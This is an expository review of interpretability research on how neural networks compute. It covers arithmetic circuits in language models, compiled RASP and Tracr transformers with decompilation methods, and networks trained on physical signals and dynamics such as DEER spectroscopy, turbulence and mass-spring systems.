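*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts the research on arithmetic into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp, but the two are closer than those names suggest. A neuron whose activity follows a wave with period 10 might be most active when the answer is 5, 15, 25 and so on, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as detecting answers that end in 5. A neuron that follows a wave with a longer period is active over a stretch of consecutive answers, which they would call a range.

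Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connect the two descriptions in Llama-3.1-8B. They found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, which fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron alone looks like a heuristic, but the outputs of a group add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on one circle. Removing the 28 neurons cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer's MLP cut it only to 86%.

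The same neurons help to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, and later layers convert 14 to February. It doesn't run the clock algorithm with 12 hours, even though its activations arrange the months in a circle. Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching activations from such questions into ordinary sums. In over 60% of cases, the model then output the unconverted sum, such as 14 for the August question, sometimes with 100 added. The extra 100 makes sense if the sum is stored on circles whose periods all divide 100.

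Their account is also incomplete. A neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, which would make the products in the trigonometric identities easy to compute. In the calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one weighted sum for each number. In plain addition, both weighted sums depend on both numbers, and it is less clear how the neurons combine them. Moving the sum around the circles changed the model's answer only when the researchers also made the signal ten times as strong as usual, which suggests that other parts of the network contribute.

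The months example shows that a pattern in the activations can suggest the wrong procedure. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a larger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe could not read the last digit from the LSTM any better than chance. Peaks alone are therefore poor evidence of an algorithm, much weaker than the patching experiments on the helix.

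### The sum 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They trained a set of 30 million features to imitate the model's MLP layers, then followed the influence of each feature on later ones. They found two main paths:

- Approximate size: a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates one for sums near 92.
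- Last digit: a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates one for sums that end in 5.

Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be off by up to 4 without affecting the answer, so this method doesn't need to carry either.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation as well and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that Claude learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text, and learned to add by a different process. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes the general point that a model's explanation is a second computation, which may never use the information that produced the answer. (People's accounts of their own thinking can be wrong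 too, as *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) notes.)

Claude's description is familiar but not faithful. Every step is correct arithmetic, and one part is true, since Claude does look up 6 + 9 in a memorised table. Mistakes can help test the rest. Someone who forgets to carry gets an answer that is 10 too low. Someone who combines a last digit with a bad estimate can also be off by 10, in either direction. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that over 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, which fits both methods. But a person can only forget to carry when the last digits add up to at least 10, and such sums were no more common among the answers that were 10 too low than among the rest. GPT-J's mistakes therefore don't look like forgotten carries. The researchers think they arise when the later layers read the answer from the helix, because those layers also give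 high scores to numbers 10 away from the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the last-digit path on a task that doesn't look like addition. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active when Claude fills in the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude wrote 1998.

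It is harder to show that Claude never carries a digit when it adds. Lindsey and colleagues get satisfying insight from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures a small part of what the model does. Claude could be carrying digits in the part they can't see.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for carries in Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Probes could read them from the activations. Dalton then took pairs of sums that differed in whether a 1 was carried into a particular column, and swapped the activations that seemed to represent the carry. This should have changed the digit in that column and no other. A method that learns which part of the activation to swap produced that change in 12.5% of 64 cases in the finished model, and direct patching never did. As Dalton acknowledges,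 the model may still carry, because it may store the carry elsewhere or in a form that these methods miss.

Carrying may matter more when a model writes out its working before it answers, because it can then read the carry from the text in later steps. Dalton blocked a model's attention to individual steps of its written working. In the finished model, blocking steps about carries changed later predictions more than blocking random steps. So "I carried the 1" could be at least partly true of a worked solution even if it is false of a one-word answer.

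### Whether a better-tested story would have passed

People who want explanations in human concepts can fairly reply that the explanation that failed in the 36 + 59 case had never been tested. A child could also follow the one that passed testing: the answer is about 92 and ends in 5, so it must be 95. Approximate size and last digit are both task concepts, which people use to check their sums.

This reply is right that 36 + 59 gives us a reason to distrust familiar stories, but not to avoid familiar words. But it also implies that an explanation's familiarity has no bearing on whether it is true. Researchers needed tracing and interventions to find a better account than the more familiar schoolbook one. Familiar words also leave out part of the explanation. "Near 92" is a rough label for a feature that responds in a particular pattern, and predicting which sums Claude gets wrong would require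 knowing that pattern.

Models might learn to describe themselves more accurately. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes training models to predict how they would behave in altered situations. This training may not help much with addition, because the schoolbook method and the two-path method give the same answer to nearly every sum.

### When a mixture of methods is an algorithm

All three accounts describe models that combine remainders with an approximate size, whether through circles and a line, rules about digits and ranges, or the two paths in Claude. At that level of detail, a known algorithm seems to be the right category for short sums. Nikankin and colleagues object that a genuine algorithm would always give the right answer. But a slide rule follows an imprecise algorithm and often gets the last digit wrong.

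A better reason for doubt is that an algorithm specifies how its parts fit together, so changing one part should produce a particular new answer. The swap that turned 1995 into 1998 and the patches from months to sums can test this well, but ablations can't.

A similar experiment could distinguish the two-path method from the schoolbook one. Suppose a model is adding 40 and 59, and researchers change only its representation of the answer's last digit, from 9 to 1. The model should output 91 if it works out the tens separately, or 101 if it picks the number closest to 99 that ends in 1. If it uses a loose collection of rules, the results might not consistently follow either pattern. Researchers should also replace the neurons with the proposed formula, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did, and report how much performance is lost on new sums, because a second method could account for the loss.

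Longer numbers would be a harder test, because they take up several tokens and a carry may have to pass from one to the next. Most of this work uses numbers that the model reads as a single token. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. This resembles the schoolbook method, but Dalton reports that patching the mechanisms they found failed to adjust the carries properly. Dalton also knows of no work establishing that a reasoning model, the kind trained to work through problems in writing, uses a conventional algorithm.

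## Compiled transformers: networks whose program is known

A compiled transformer is a network whose program is known in advance, because a person wrote the program and a compiler turned it into weights. If an interpretability method gives a wrong account of such a network, researchers can find the error by comparing the account with the program. They have no such reference for how GPT-J or Claude adds numbers, so when they disagree about it, they can only run more experiments.

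### A program and its weights

The programs are written in RASP, a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP variable holds one value for each token of the input. Some operations change each value separately, as an MLP layer does. Two others move information between tokens and together correspond to an attention head. "Select" compares positions in pairs and marks the pairs that meet a condition. "Aggregate" then gives each position the average of the values at the positions marked for it.

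Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, described a compiler for these programs. Their main example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each x with a 1. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input "x a c x", this gives:

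| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr reserves a separate part of the residual stream for each variable. The residual stream in this model has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including which token is at each position and where it stands, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The model has four layers:

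1. The first attention layer does nothing. It is there only because the architecture has to start with one.
2. The first MLP layer writes is_x into its dimension.
3. The second attention layer carries out the select and aggregate steps, and writes the result into the dimension for frac_prevs.
4. The second MLP layer does nothing, and the model outputs frac_prevs.

Even a compiled network can compute quantities that its program doesn't mention. Tracr's program for sorting a list counts how many numbers are smaller than each number and uses that count as the number's position in the sorted list. Attention produces averages rather than counts, so Tracr adds a marker at the start of the text and has the attention head average over the marker and the selected positions, with a value of 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. If three numbers are smaller, the average is 1/4, and the next MLP layer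 converts 1/4 to 3. A researcher who knew the program and looked for a count in the attention layer's output would find the reciprocal of the count plus one, and might be puzzled.

### Squeezing the variables together

Trained networks don't reserve a dimension for every variable, so Lindner and colleagues compressed their compiled models. They kept the weights fixed and trained one matrix to translate between the original residual stream and a smaller one. The training objective was to match both the original model's output and its activations after each layer.

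The model that tracks the fraction of x's worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. In a version with 8 dimensions, the variables the task needs mostly kept their own dimensions. The dimensions for the letters a, b and c disappeared, since the task doesn't need them. The position labels, only one of which is active at a time, ended up in superposition. The researchers could see this directly because they knew every feature beforehand.

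The sorting model changed in a less expected way. It still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 would be a match. Tracr had used a separate dimension for each place in the list that a number could move to, while the compressed model seems to have stored the place as a single number. Lindner and colleagues treat this as a departure from the program, since the compiler's labels no longer show what the dimensions hold. It is less clear whether the model runs a different algorithm, because the original RASP language doesn't specify how to store a place. Someone who describes both models at the level of RASP could say that they run the same program.

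### What a known answer is good for

Tracr produces unusually simple weights. Most are zero, and each variable has its own coordinates in the activations, so anyone with the labels can read it off. Lindner and colleagues therefore call success on compiled models a minimum bar for an interpretability method. Failure is more informative, though they note that a method might fail because it relies on some property that only trained networks have.

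RASP programs are slow to write, which has limited the number of test cases. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, asked language models to write them. GPT-4-turbo, one of the best models at the time, got 57 of 101 programs right with up to five attempts at each, but solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the missing programs by hand and released 121 programs with their compiled weights. They recommend using the collection to test methods but not to develop them, because a method tuned on such tidy weights may not work on anything else.

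Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made test cases with more realistic weights by training transformers to follow a known program. During training, they ran the same patching experiments on the compiled model and the new one, and penalised the new one whenever its output differed. But the parts meant to carry out the program could pass all these tests while other parts, which had not been patched, also contributed to the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore patched those other parts too, and penalised any effect on the output.

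The result is a set of 86 small models whose weights are distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had shown no clear difference between the two.

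Still, the ranking may partly reflect how the researchers made the models. Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change would affect the output, and gradients in these models are unusually small. The known circuits are also imperfect, since setting parts outside them to zero sometimes changes the output, although replacing those parts with their average activation doesn't. Unlike a language model, which does thousands of things, each of these models does only one.

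### Training a network to decompile

Tracr compiles programs into weights, so it can supply training data for a network that does the reverse. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random programs, compiled them, and trained a transformer to write each program from its weights. On 1,000 new programs, 73% of the transformer's answers did the same thing as the original program, including the 26% that were identical to it.

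Some of the differences are harmless. In one case the decompiler wrote "replace negative numbers with zero" where the original took the absolute value, but the variable was a count, so it could never be negative. Others may matter more. In a sample of 10,000 of the random programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, though only about 5% had a duplicate with the same text. So a decompiled program can behave correctly without being the one that was compiled into the weights.

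The approach is far from practical. The decompiler is about a thousand times as large as the networks it decompiles, and it has been tried only on compiled weights. Thurnherr and Riesen also say it would be wrong to call its output human-readable, because a person may need several minutes to work out what even 5 to 12 lines of RASP do.

### Programs from trained networks

It would be more useful to get programs out of networks that learned their weights. One way is to change the architecture. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable programs from a "Discrete Transformer" designed for the purpose. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, instead start from small GPT-2-style transformers trained in the usual way. Their method has two stages:

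1. Rewrite the network as a program in a dialect of RASP, with a variable for each path that information can take through the layers. Huang and colleagues prove that this can be exact, provided that layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations, can be replaced by a fixed linear operation.
2. Delete as many lines as possible, using interventions to check which ones matter, and replace the remaining matrices with simple named operations where this works. The decompilation counts as a success if the short program gives the same answer as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

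The second stage is essential. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the first stage turned a one-layer network into a program of 56 lines and a four-layer network into one of 16,201,616 lines. The second stage reduced both to the same three-line program, which measures how often each character occurs and picks the most frequent.

Earlier work had suggested that a transformer trained on short inputs will handle longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. Huang and colleagues hypothesized that this is because the network learns such a program, in which case the networks that handle longer inputs should be the ones that can be decompiled. They trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The tasks included sorting, counting and copying, as well as 17 formal languages, in which the network has to learn which symbols a rule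 allows next.

| | Handled longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Some of the programs are easy to follow. To copy a list without repeats, the network labels each position with the token before it, finds the position whose label matches the token it has just written, and writes the token there. To sort a list, it attends most to the numbers slightly larger than the one it has just written, and picks the nearest. When no larger number is left, its attention spreads out, and a later step uses this as the signal to stop. The researchers found no named operation for this step, and worked out what it does from its response to sample inputs. Tracr's sorting program instead counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, and places all the numbers at once, whereas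 the trained network writes them one at a time.

The successes support the hypothesis, but the failures are harder to interpret. The networks for five formal languages were perfect at every length but still didn't decompile, because replacing layer normalisation changed their behaviour too much. One of these languages consists of brackets nested up to three deep. The method worked for depths of 2, 4 and 12, so a short program probably exists for depth 3 too. The network for binary addition got only half of the short sums right, so its failure to decompile is weak evidence about networks that can add.

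Networks that fail on long inputs pose a further difficulty, because a program had to match their answers at all lengths, including their mistakes. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on the longest, and asked only for a match on the short ones. Three passed the layer-normalisation step that had stopped them before. The other three still matched almost nothing once layer normalisation was made linear. So at least some networks do a simple task well in a way that this method can't simplify.

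Whether a network decompiles, and into which program, also depends partly on chance. For each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting points, and 56 of the 80 decompiled. All ten networks trained to find the most frequent character gave the same program. On the task of copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, all ten networks handled longer inputs, but only seven decompiled, and those seven gave four different programs.

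### Comparing networks without naming the program

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether researchers can tell that two networks run the same program before they know what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. To test this, they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network, allowing for any linear change of basis. The score is 1 if the variants are no closer than the other network and 0 if they are always closer.

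Sun and Toneva used compiled models to check the score against known answers. They wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Using Gupta and colleagues' training method, they made 100 networks for each program. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high, pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting program and one counting program averaged 0.01.

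They also tried language models on the task of naming who receives something. Pairs of models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 across the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. If the result holds up, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one. But models in the same family also share training data and much of their design, which might make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. A better test would pair models from the same family that are known to use different algorithms.

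The score also depends on how networks store their variables. The compressed sorting model uses a single number where Tracr uses separate dimensions. A weighted sum can convert the dimensions into the number, but not the number back into the dimensions. A measure based on linear changes of basis would count this as a difference, even if both models take the same steps.

### Starting from the algorithm

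Researchers can also put a known algorithm into a network before training and try to keep it there. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) do this for recognising textures, such as fabric or gravel, in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*. They distinguish a generic interpretation, which fits every network with a given architecture, from a specific one, which depends on the trained weights.

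Their algorithm is the scattering transform. It slides wavelets, which are short wave patterns of a particular size and direction, over the image and keeps only the strength of each response. It then does the same to the result with further wavelets, and finally averages over a large area. With two wavelets ψ₁ and ψ₂, an image x gives the

average of | |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂ |

where ⋆ stands for sliding a pattern over an image. Nobody looks at gravel this way, but engineers know what each step measures. Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights so that it computes exactly this, then trained it with a penalty for moving away from those weights.

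On DTD, a collection of texture photographs, the fixed algorithm was right 35.4% of the time. Training raised this to 43.3% without the penalty and 40.8% with the strongest penalty. A network with the same architecture and a random start reached 34.1%. Starting from the known algorithm therefore gave higher accuracy than starting at random, and keeping the network close to that algorithm lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

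How much of the algorithm survives is less certain. A wavelet's values must average to zero. The typical filter in the trained networks came close to this, but filters that started from random values did not. The worst filters drifted further as the training set grew, though the penalty limited this. Zhang and colleagues also found that the trained filters stayed closer to the original family of wavelets than random-start filters that had moved equally far, but this shows little because the random filters were never wavelets. Training also let the network combine channels that the original algorithm keeps separate, and checks on individual filters can't reveal what these combinations do. The gain in accuracy has to come from the changes, so the original algorithm can't fully explain it.

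### Whether a readable program explains

The program for brackets nested up to four deep is a good test, because it is short and one of its variables has no meaning in the task. A person checks brackets by counting how many are open. The network instead works out what share of the text so far consists of opening brackets, of closing brackets, and of the marker at the start. It allows another opening bracket if

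share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of the start marker

People don't need to know the start marker's share of the text to check brackets. But the marker occurs exactly once, so its share of n tokens is 1/n, and dividing the other shares by it turns them back into counts. Two open brackets in 40 tokens give a difference of 0.05, which is twice the marker's share of 0.025. The sparse transformer that Gao and colleagues studied also averaged over brackets, and it made mistakes on long lists because the average shrank. Here the difference is compared with the marker's share, which shrinks at the same rate.

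This seems to be a real explanation. It shows why the network works on lengths that weren't in its training data, and it predicts that a second start marker in the text will make the network wrongly allow brackets nested eight deep. Someone who thinks explanations need human concepts could reply that the program only makes sense once we see that the shares add up to a count of open brackets. That is true, and it suggests that readers need task concepts to understand what the variables achieve together, even though the individual variables don't have to match any.

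Thurnherr and Riesen's random programs are fully known, and a reader can trace any input through them by hand. But nobody designed them to accomplish anything, so there may be no purpose to discover and no shortcut for predicting their behaviour in general. In Marr's terms, they have an algorithm but no computational level. Such a program still explains how the network produces a particular output, which is enough to check an intervention or find a bug, but it does little to help the reader predict the output for a new input.

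### How typical these networks are

Huang and colleagues' counts don't show how often trained networks contain short programs. For the formal languages, and for the algorithmic tasks on which no network succeeded, they kept the network that did best on longer inputs. All their networks are small, learned a single task, and encode positions in a way that most modern language models no longer use. The researchers doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, but think parts of one might. The procedure for copying a list resembles attention heads that others have found in real language models.

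To find out, researchers would first need to know how often the method misses a program that exists. The InterpBench models are suited to this because they have realistic weights and known programs, although the method might need adapting. If it failed on half of them, its failures on other networks would be weak evidence that those networks contain no program. Researchers could also check for false positives with networks trained to memorise random answers, since any short program found in them would be spurious. After that, they could choose the tasks in advance, decompile every network they train rather than the best ones, and report how often decompilation succeeds. For language models, they could pick a narrow ability such as copying or closing brackets, extract a program for it, and test the program on longer and stranger inputs than any used to find it.

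## Networks trained on signals and physics

Physicists often know the exact law behind a signal, even when nobody has written a program for what a network does with that signal. The law determines the right answer, but a network could compute it in different ways. Researchers can therefore compare the network with the law, but they have less to compare it with than if a compiler had built the network from a known program.

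### From spin signals to distances

Chemists can measure distances inside a protein by attaching two magnetic tags and recording how the tags affect each other over time, a method known as DEER (double electron–electron resonance). Two tags at a distance r produce an oscillation whose frequency is proportional to 1/r³, so doubling the distance makes it eight times slower. The molecules in a sample take many shapes, and the measured signal Γ adds up the contributions of many distances:

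Γ(t) = ∫ p(r) γ(r, t) dr

Here p(r) is how common the distance r is, and γ(r, t) is the signal from tags at that distance. Calculating Γ from p is straightforward, but recovering p from Γ is an "ill-posed" problem, because very different distributions can give almost the same signal, and a little noise can change the answer completely. Conventional software handles this by regularisation, which favours some answers, usually smooth ones.

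DEERNet is a small network that learned to recover distances from simulated signals with realistic noise and background. Its makers hadn't expected it to work, but it matched the best conventional solver. In *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups*, Amey, Keeley and colleagues (2021) set out to explain how the network does this.

The simplest DEERNet has two layers of weights. The first takes in 256 samples of the signal in order of time, and the second puts out 256 values in order of distance. The neurons in between have no order at all, since training starts from random weights and it makes no difference which neuron does which job. Both weight matrices therefore look like noise. To put the middle in order, Amey and colleagues looked for a rotation P of the first layer's outputs that makes

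‖D P W X‖²

as small as possible. W is the first layer's weight matrix, X is a large collection of input signals, and D takes the second derivative, which measures how sharply a curve bends. In other words, they rotated the outputs until they were smooth. P has to be a rotation because otherwise the smoothest choice would be P = 0, which wipes out the signal. Undoing the rotation before the next step leaves the network's answers unchanged, so this "descrambling" is purely a change of basis, like the reordering that revealed waves in networks for modular multiplication.

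After descrambling, a Fourier transform showed the first layer doing three things at once:

- It blocks high frequencies, which are mostly noise. This is a low-pass filter.
- It blocks frequencies near zero, which removes the steady background. This is a notch filter.
- It rearranges the remaining frequencies along a curve close to a cube root, apparently to compensate for the 1/r³ in the physics.

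The second layer converts fast oscillations into short distances and slow ones into long distances. Amey and colleagues broke it down into pairs of patterns, each an input the layer responds to and the output it produces. The inputs were slightly distorted sine waves. The outputs resembled Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family of curves for approximating functions, each with more wiggles than the last. The network regularises the problem by using only the less wiggly curves, so it can't produce a jagged distribution. It is unclear why the outputs resemble Chebyshev polynomials in particular.

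To check this account, Amey and colleagues built a replacement for the network from two standard filters and one matrix calculated with a textbook regularisation formula. It performed about as well as the network on a large set of signals, although they occasionally had to adjust the filters' frequency bands, always for a physical reason. The replacement omits the nonlinear function between the network's two layers, which suggests that this function matters little.

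Good performance alone wouldn't show that DEERNet works the same way, so most of the evidence has to come from the weights. Some of that evidence depends on the descrambling method. A wave's contribution to ‖D P W X‖² grows with the fourth power of its frequency, so the best rotation turns a layer's strongest output patterns into the slowest waves, whatever the layer does. The waves in the middle of the network are therefore partly a product of descrambling, and so is the cube-root curve, which relates input frequencies to frequencies in the middle. The evidence for the two filters is stronger, because a rotation can't change how strongly the first layer responds to a given input, and so can't make it appear to block noise. A rotation also can't affect the patterns at the distance end, where the Chebyshev polynomials appeared. Descrambling a network with random weights would show how much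 the method contributes to the other results.

DEERNet consists of 100 networks trained from different random starting points, which together indicate how certain an answer is. Amey and colleagues reached the same interpretation for all of them, apart from details such as signs and shifts. Networks that do modular addition differ from one another much more.

They were less comfortable with how much expertise the work took. They admit that a non-specialist may still not understand the descrambled matrix, though nobody could understand the original. They add that their networks had so far learned only mathematics that people already know, although unfamiliar mathematics would also have been harder for them to spot.

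### Filters in a turbulence model

Larger networks can have recognisable parts without having a recognisable algorithm. A computer model of the atmosphere or ocean divides the fluid into grid cells, but eddies smaller than a cell still affect the larger flow. Subel, Guan and colleagues trained networks to estimate that effect in simulations of two-dimensional turbulence (*Explaining the physics of transfer learning in data-driven turbulence modeling*, 2023). Each network has 11 layers and about a million weights, most of them in kernels. A kernel is a 5 × 5 grid of weights that slides across a map and computes a weighted sum at every point.

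The researchers could interpret the kernels only after taking their Fourier transforms. Many kernels were low-pass filters, which keep broad features of the flow, or high-pass filters, which keep fine detail. Others were band-pass filters or Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and direction. In Rice University's *Scientific AI's 'black box' is no match for 200-year-old method*, the team's leader, Pedram Hassanzadeh, says that physicists recognise these filters at once, but that before neural networks, nobody knew how to combine them correctly.

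Finding filters in this kind of network isn't surprising. Sliding any kernel over a map multiplies each frequency by some factor, so every kernel is a filter. With only 5 × 5 weights, the factor can't change abruptly from one frequency to the next, so even a random kernel will show a few broad bumps that someone could name. Knowing the filters is like knowing which instructions a program uses but not their order. Subel and colleagues say that it is currently hard to understand what the whole network has learned.

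They learned more by asking what changes when a network adapts to a new flow. In one case, they retrained a single layer of a network for a flow with a Reynolds number 100 times higher than the one it was trained on (roughly, a far more turbulent flow), using a tenth as much data. In all three of their cases, the second layer was the best single layer to retrain, although the usual advice is to retrain the layers nearest the output. In one of them, retraining the tenth layer was no better than not retraining at all.

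The filters help to explain this. The old and new flows differed in their large-scale features, and retraining the second layer turned a few nearly inactive kernels into low-pass filters, which let those features through. Retraining the tenth layer produced no clear low-pass filters. However, an engineer could have chosen the right layer without knowing any of this, because Subel and colleagues also found a simpler indicator. They made small random changes to a layer's weights and measured how the loss responded, and the second layer looked much easier to train.

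A later paper on ocean turbulence, *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models* (2025), finds the same types of filter, including in flows that behave differently in different directions. Some kernels have several peaks and fit none of the types neatly. The paper concludes that clustering kernels into types is only a starting point for explaining how they process different scales.

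### A mass on a spring

A simpler physical system lets researchers write down whole candidate algorithms and test them. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers to predict the motion of a mass on a spring. A transformer sees the position x and velocity v at a series of equally spaced times and has to predict the next pair. The motion obeys

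ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0

where ẋ and ẍ are the velocity and acceleration, ω₀ sets how fast the spring oscillates and γ how quickly friction damps it. The same law can be written as a matrix A that turns the current position and velocity into their rates of change. Its rows are (0, 1) and (−ω₀², −2γ).

The researchers considered three textbook ways to step forward by a time Δt:

- A linear multistep method combines the positions, velocities and rates of change from several earlier steps. It needs the matrix AΔt.
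- A Taylor expansion starts from the latest step only and adds corrections in AΔt, (AΔt)², (AΔt)³ and so on, up to some limit.
- The matrix exponential, e^(AΔt), is what the Taylor expansion becomes if the corrections never stop. It gives the exact answer.

Without friction, the matrix exponential amounts to these two lines:

next x = x · cos(ω₀Δt) + (v/ω₀) · sin(ω₀Δt)
next v = v · cos(ω₀Δt) − ω₀x · sin(ω₀Δt)

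After a quarter of a cycle, the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so the position becomes v/ω₀ and the velocity becomes −ω₀x. A Taylor expansion that stops at the third-order term gives −0.23 for the cosine at that point, and after half a cycle it gives −3.9 instead of −1. Since the training data included time steps of up to a full cycle, an approximate method would often have failed badly.

Kantamneni and colleagues contrast these numerical methods with the formula a human physicist would use. For a spring without friction, the difference is small because the two lines above are that formula applied one step at a time.

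They tested each method by looking for its characteristic matrix inside the transformers, using four criteria:

1. A probe should be able to read the matrix from the activations.
2. Transformers that represent the matrix better should make better predictions.
3. The matrix should account for most of the variation in some layer's activations.
4. Changing the matrix inside the network should change the predictions accordingly.

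For the fourth, they replaced a layer's activations with ones reconstructed from the matrix alone and checked whether the transformer still did better than guessing the average. The results for springs without friction were:

| | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a probe reads the matrix | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
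| Share of variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of models that beat guessing | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The matrix exponential scores highest on every criterion, and the last figure means that 18 of the 25 altered transformers did better than guessing. The other two methods may score as well as they do only because their matrices are related to the exponential. When the researchers built artificial activations from the exponential alone, those methods got similar scores on the first and third criteria. The researchers also reconstructed the activations as if the time step were different, and the predictions followed the exponential more closely than they followed the other two methods.

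This is good evidence that the transformers use something very like the matrix exponential, but a method missing from the list might have done just as well. For instance, the position of a frictionless spring also obeys

next x = 2 cos(ω₀Δt) · x − previous x

which is exact and doesn't involve the velocity. A transformer that used this rule would represent the cosine, one of the three distinct entries in the matrix exponential, and would get partial credit for a method it wasn't using. To separate the two, one could alter only the latest velocity in the input. The matrix exponential would then predict a different position, but this rule wouldn't.

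The list may not include the method that transformers use for springs with friction. When Kantamneni and colleagues trained transformers on springs that oscillate while they slow down, the probe scores fell to 0.51, 0.25 and 0.54. The best of the three matrices explained 16% of the variation in activations, and all three together explained less than a quarter. The researchers offer several explanations. Friction adds quantities to encode, and predicting a spring that is coming to rest takes less precision. The transformers may also be using a method that isn't on the list, possibly one that nobody knows.

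Transformers trained only on springs that oscillate could also predict springs with so much friction that they never swing back. This gives some reason to think the transformers use a method that could be found. The textbook formulas for the two cases look quite different, since one contains sines and cosines and the other only exponentials, but a step-by-step method treats both in the same way. However, the time steps in these experiments were short, so almost any scheme for extending a smooth curve, even a crude one, would do fairly well.

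### Orbits and forces

Predicting a system well doesn't require the concepts that physicists use to explain it. Kepler used ellipses to predict the planets' positions decades before Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned Newtonian gravity. They trained a 109-million-parameter model on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions.

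They didn't look inside the network. Their test, the inductive bias probe, examines how a network generalises when it learns something new from very few examples. They also tried it on a walker who moves along a line of five places, which makes the idea easier to see. The network reads a list of moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both lead from the first place to the second. The researchers label each place 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled lists of moves, and repeat this with new labels. A network that thinks in terms of places should pass two tests:

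- Lists that end in the same place get the same label.
- Lists that end in different places often get different labels.

On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer scored 0.48 on the first test and 0.68 on the second, although before fine-tuning its top prediction for the next move was always legal. In the board game Othello, it scored 0.70 and 0.62, and its top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time. It was more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same next moves, so it seems to track little more of the board than it needs to continue the game.

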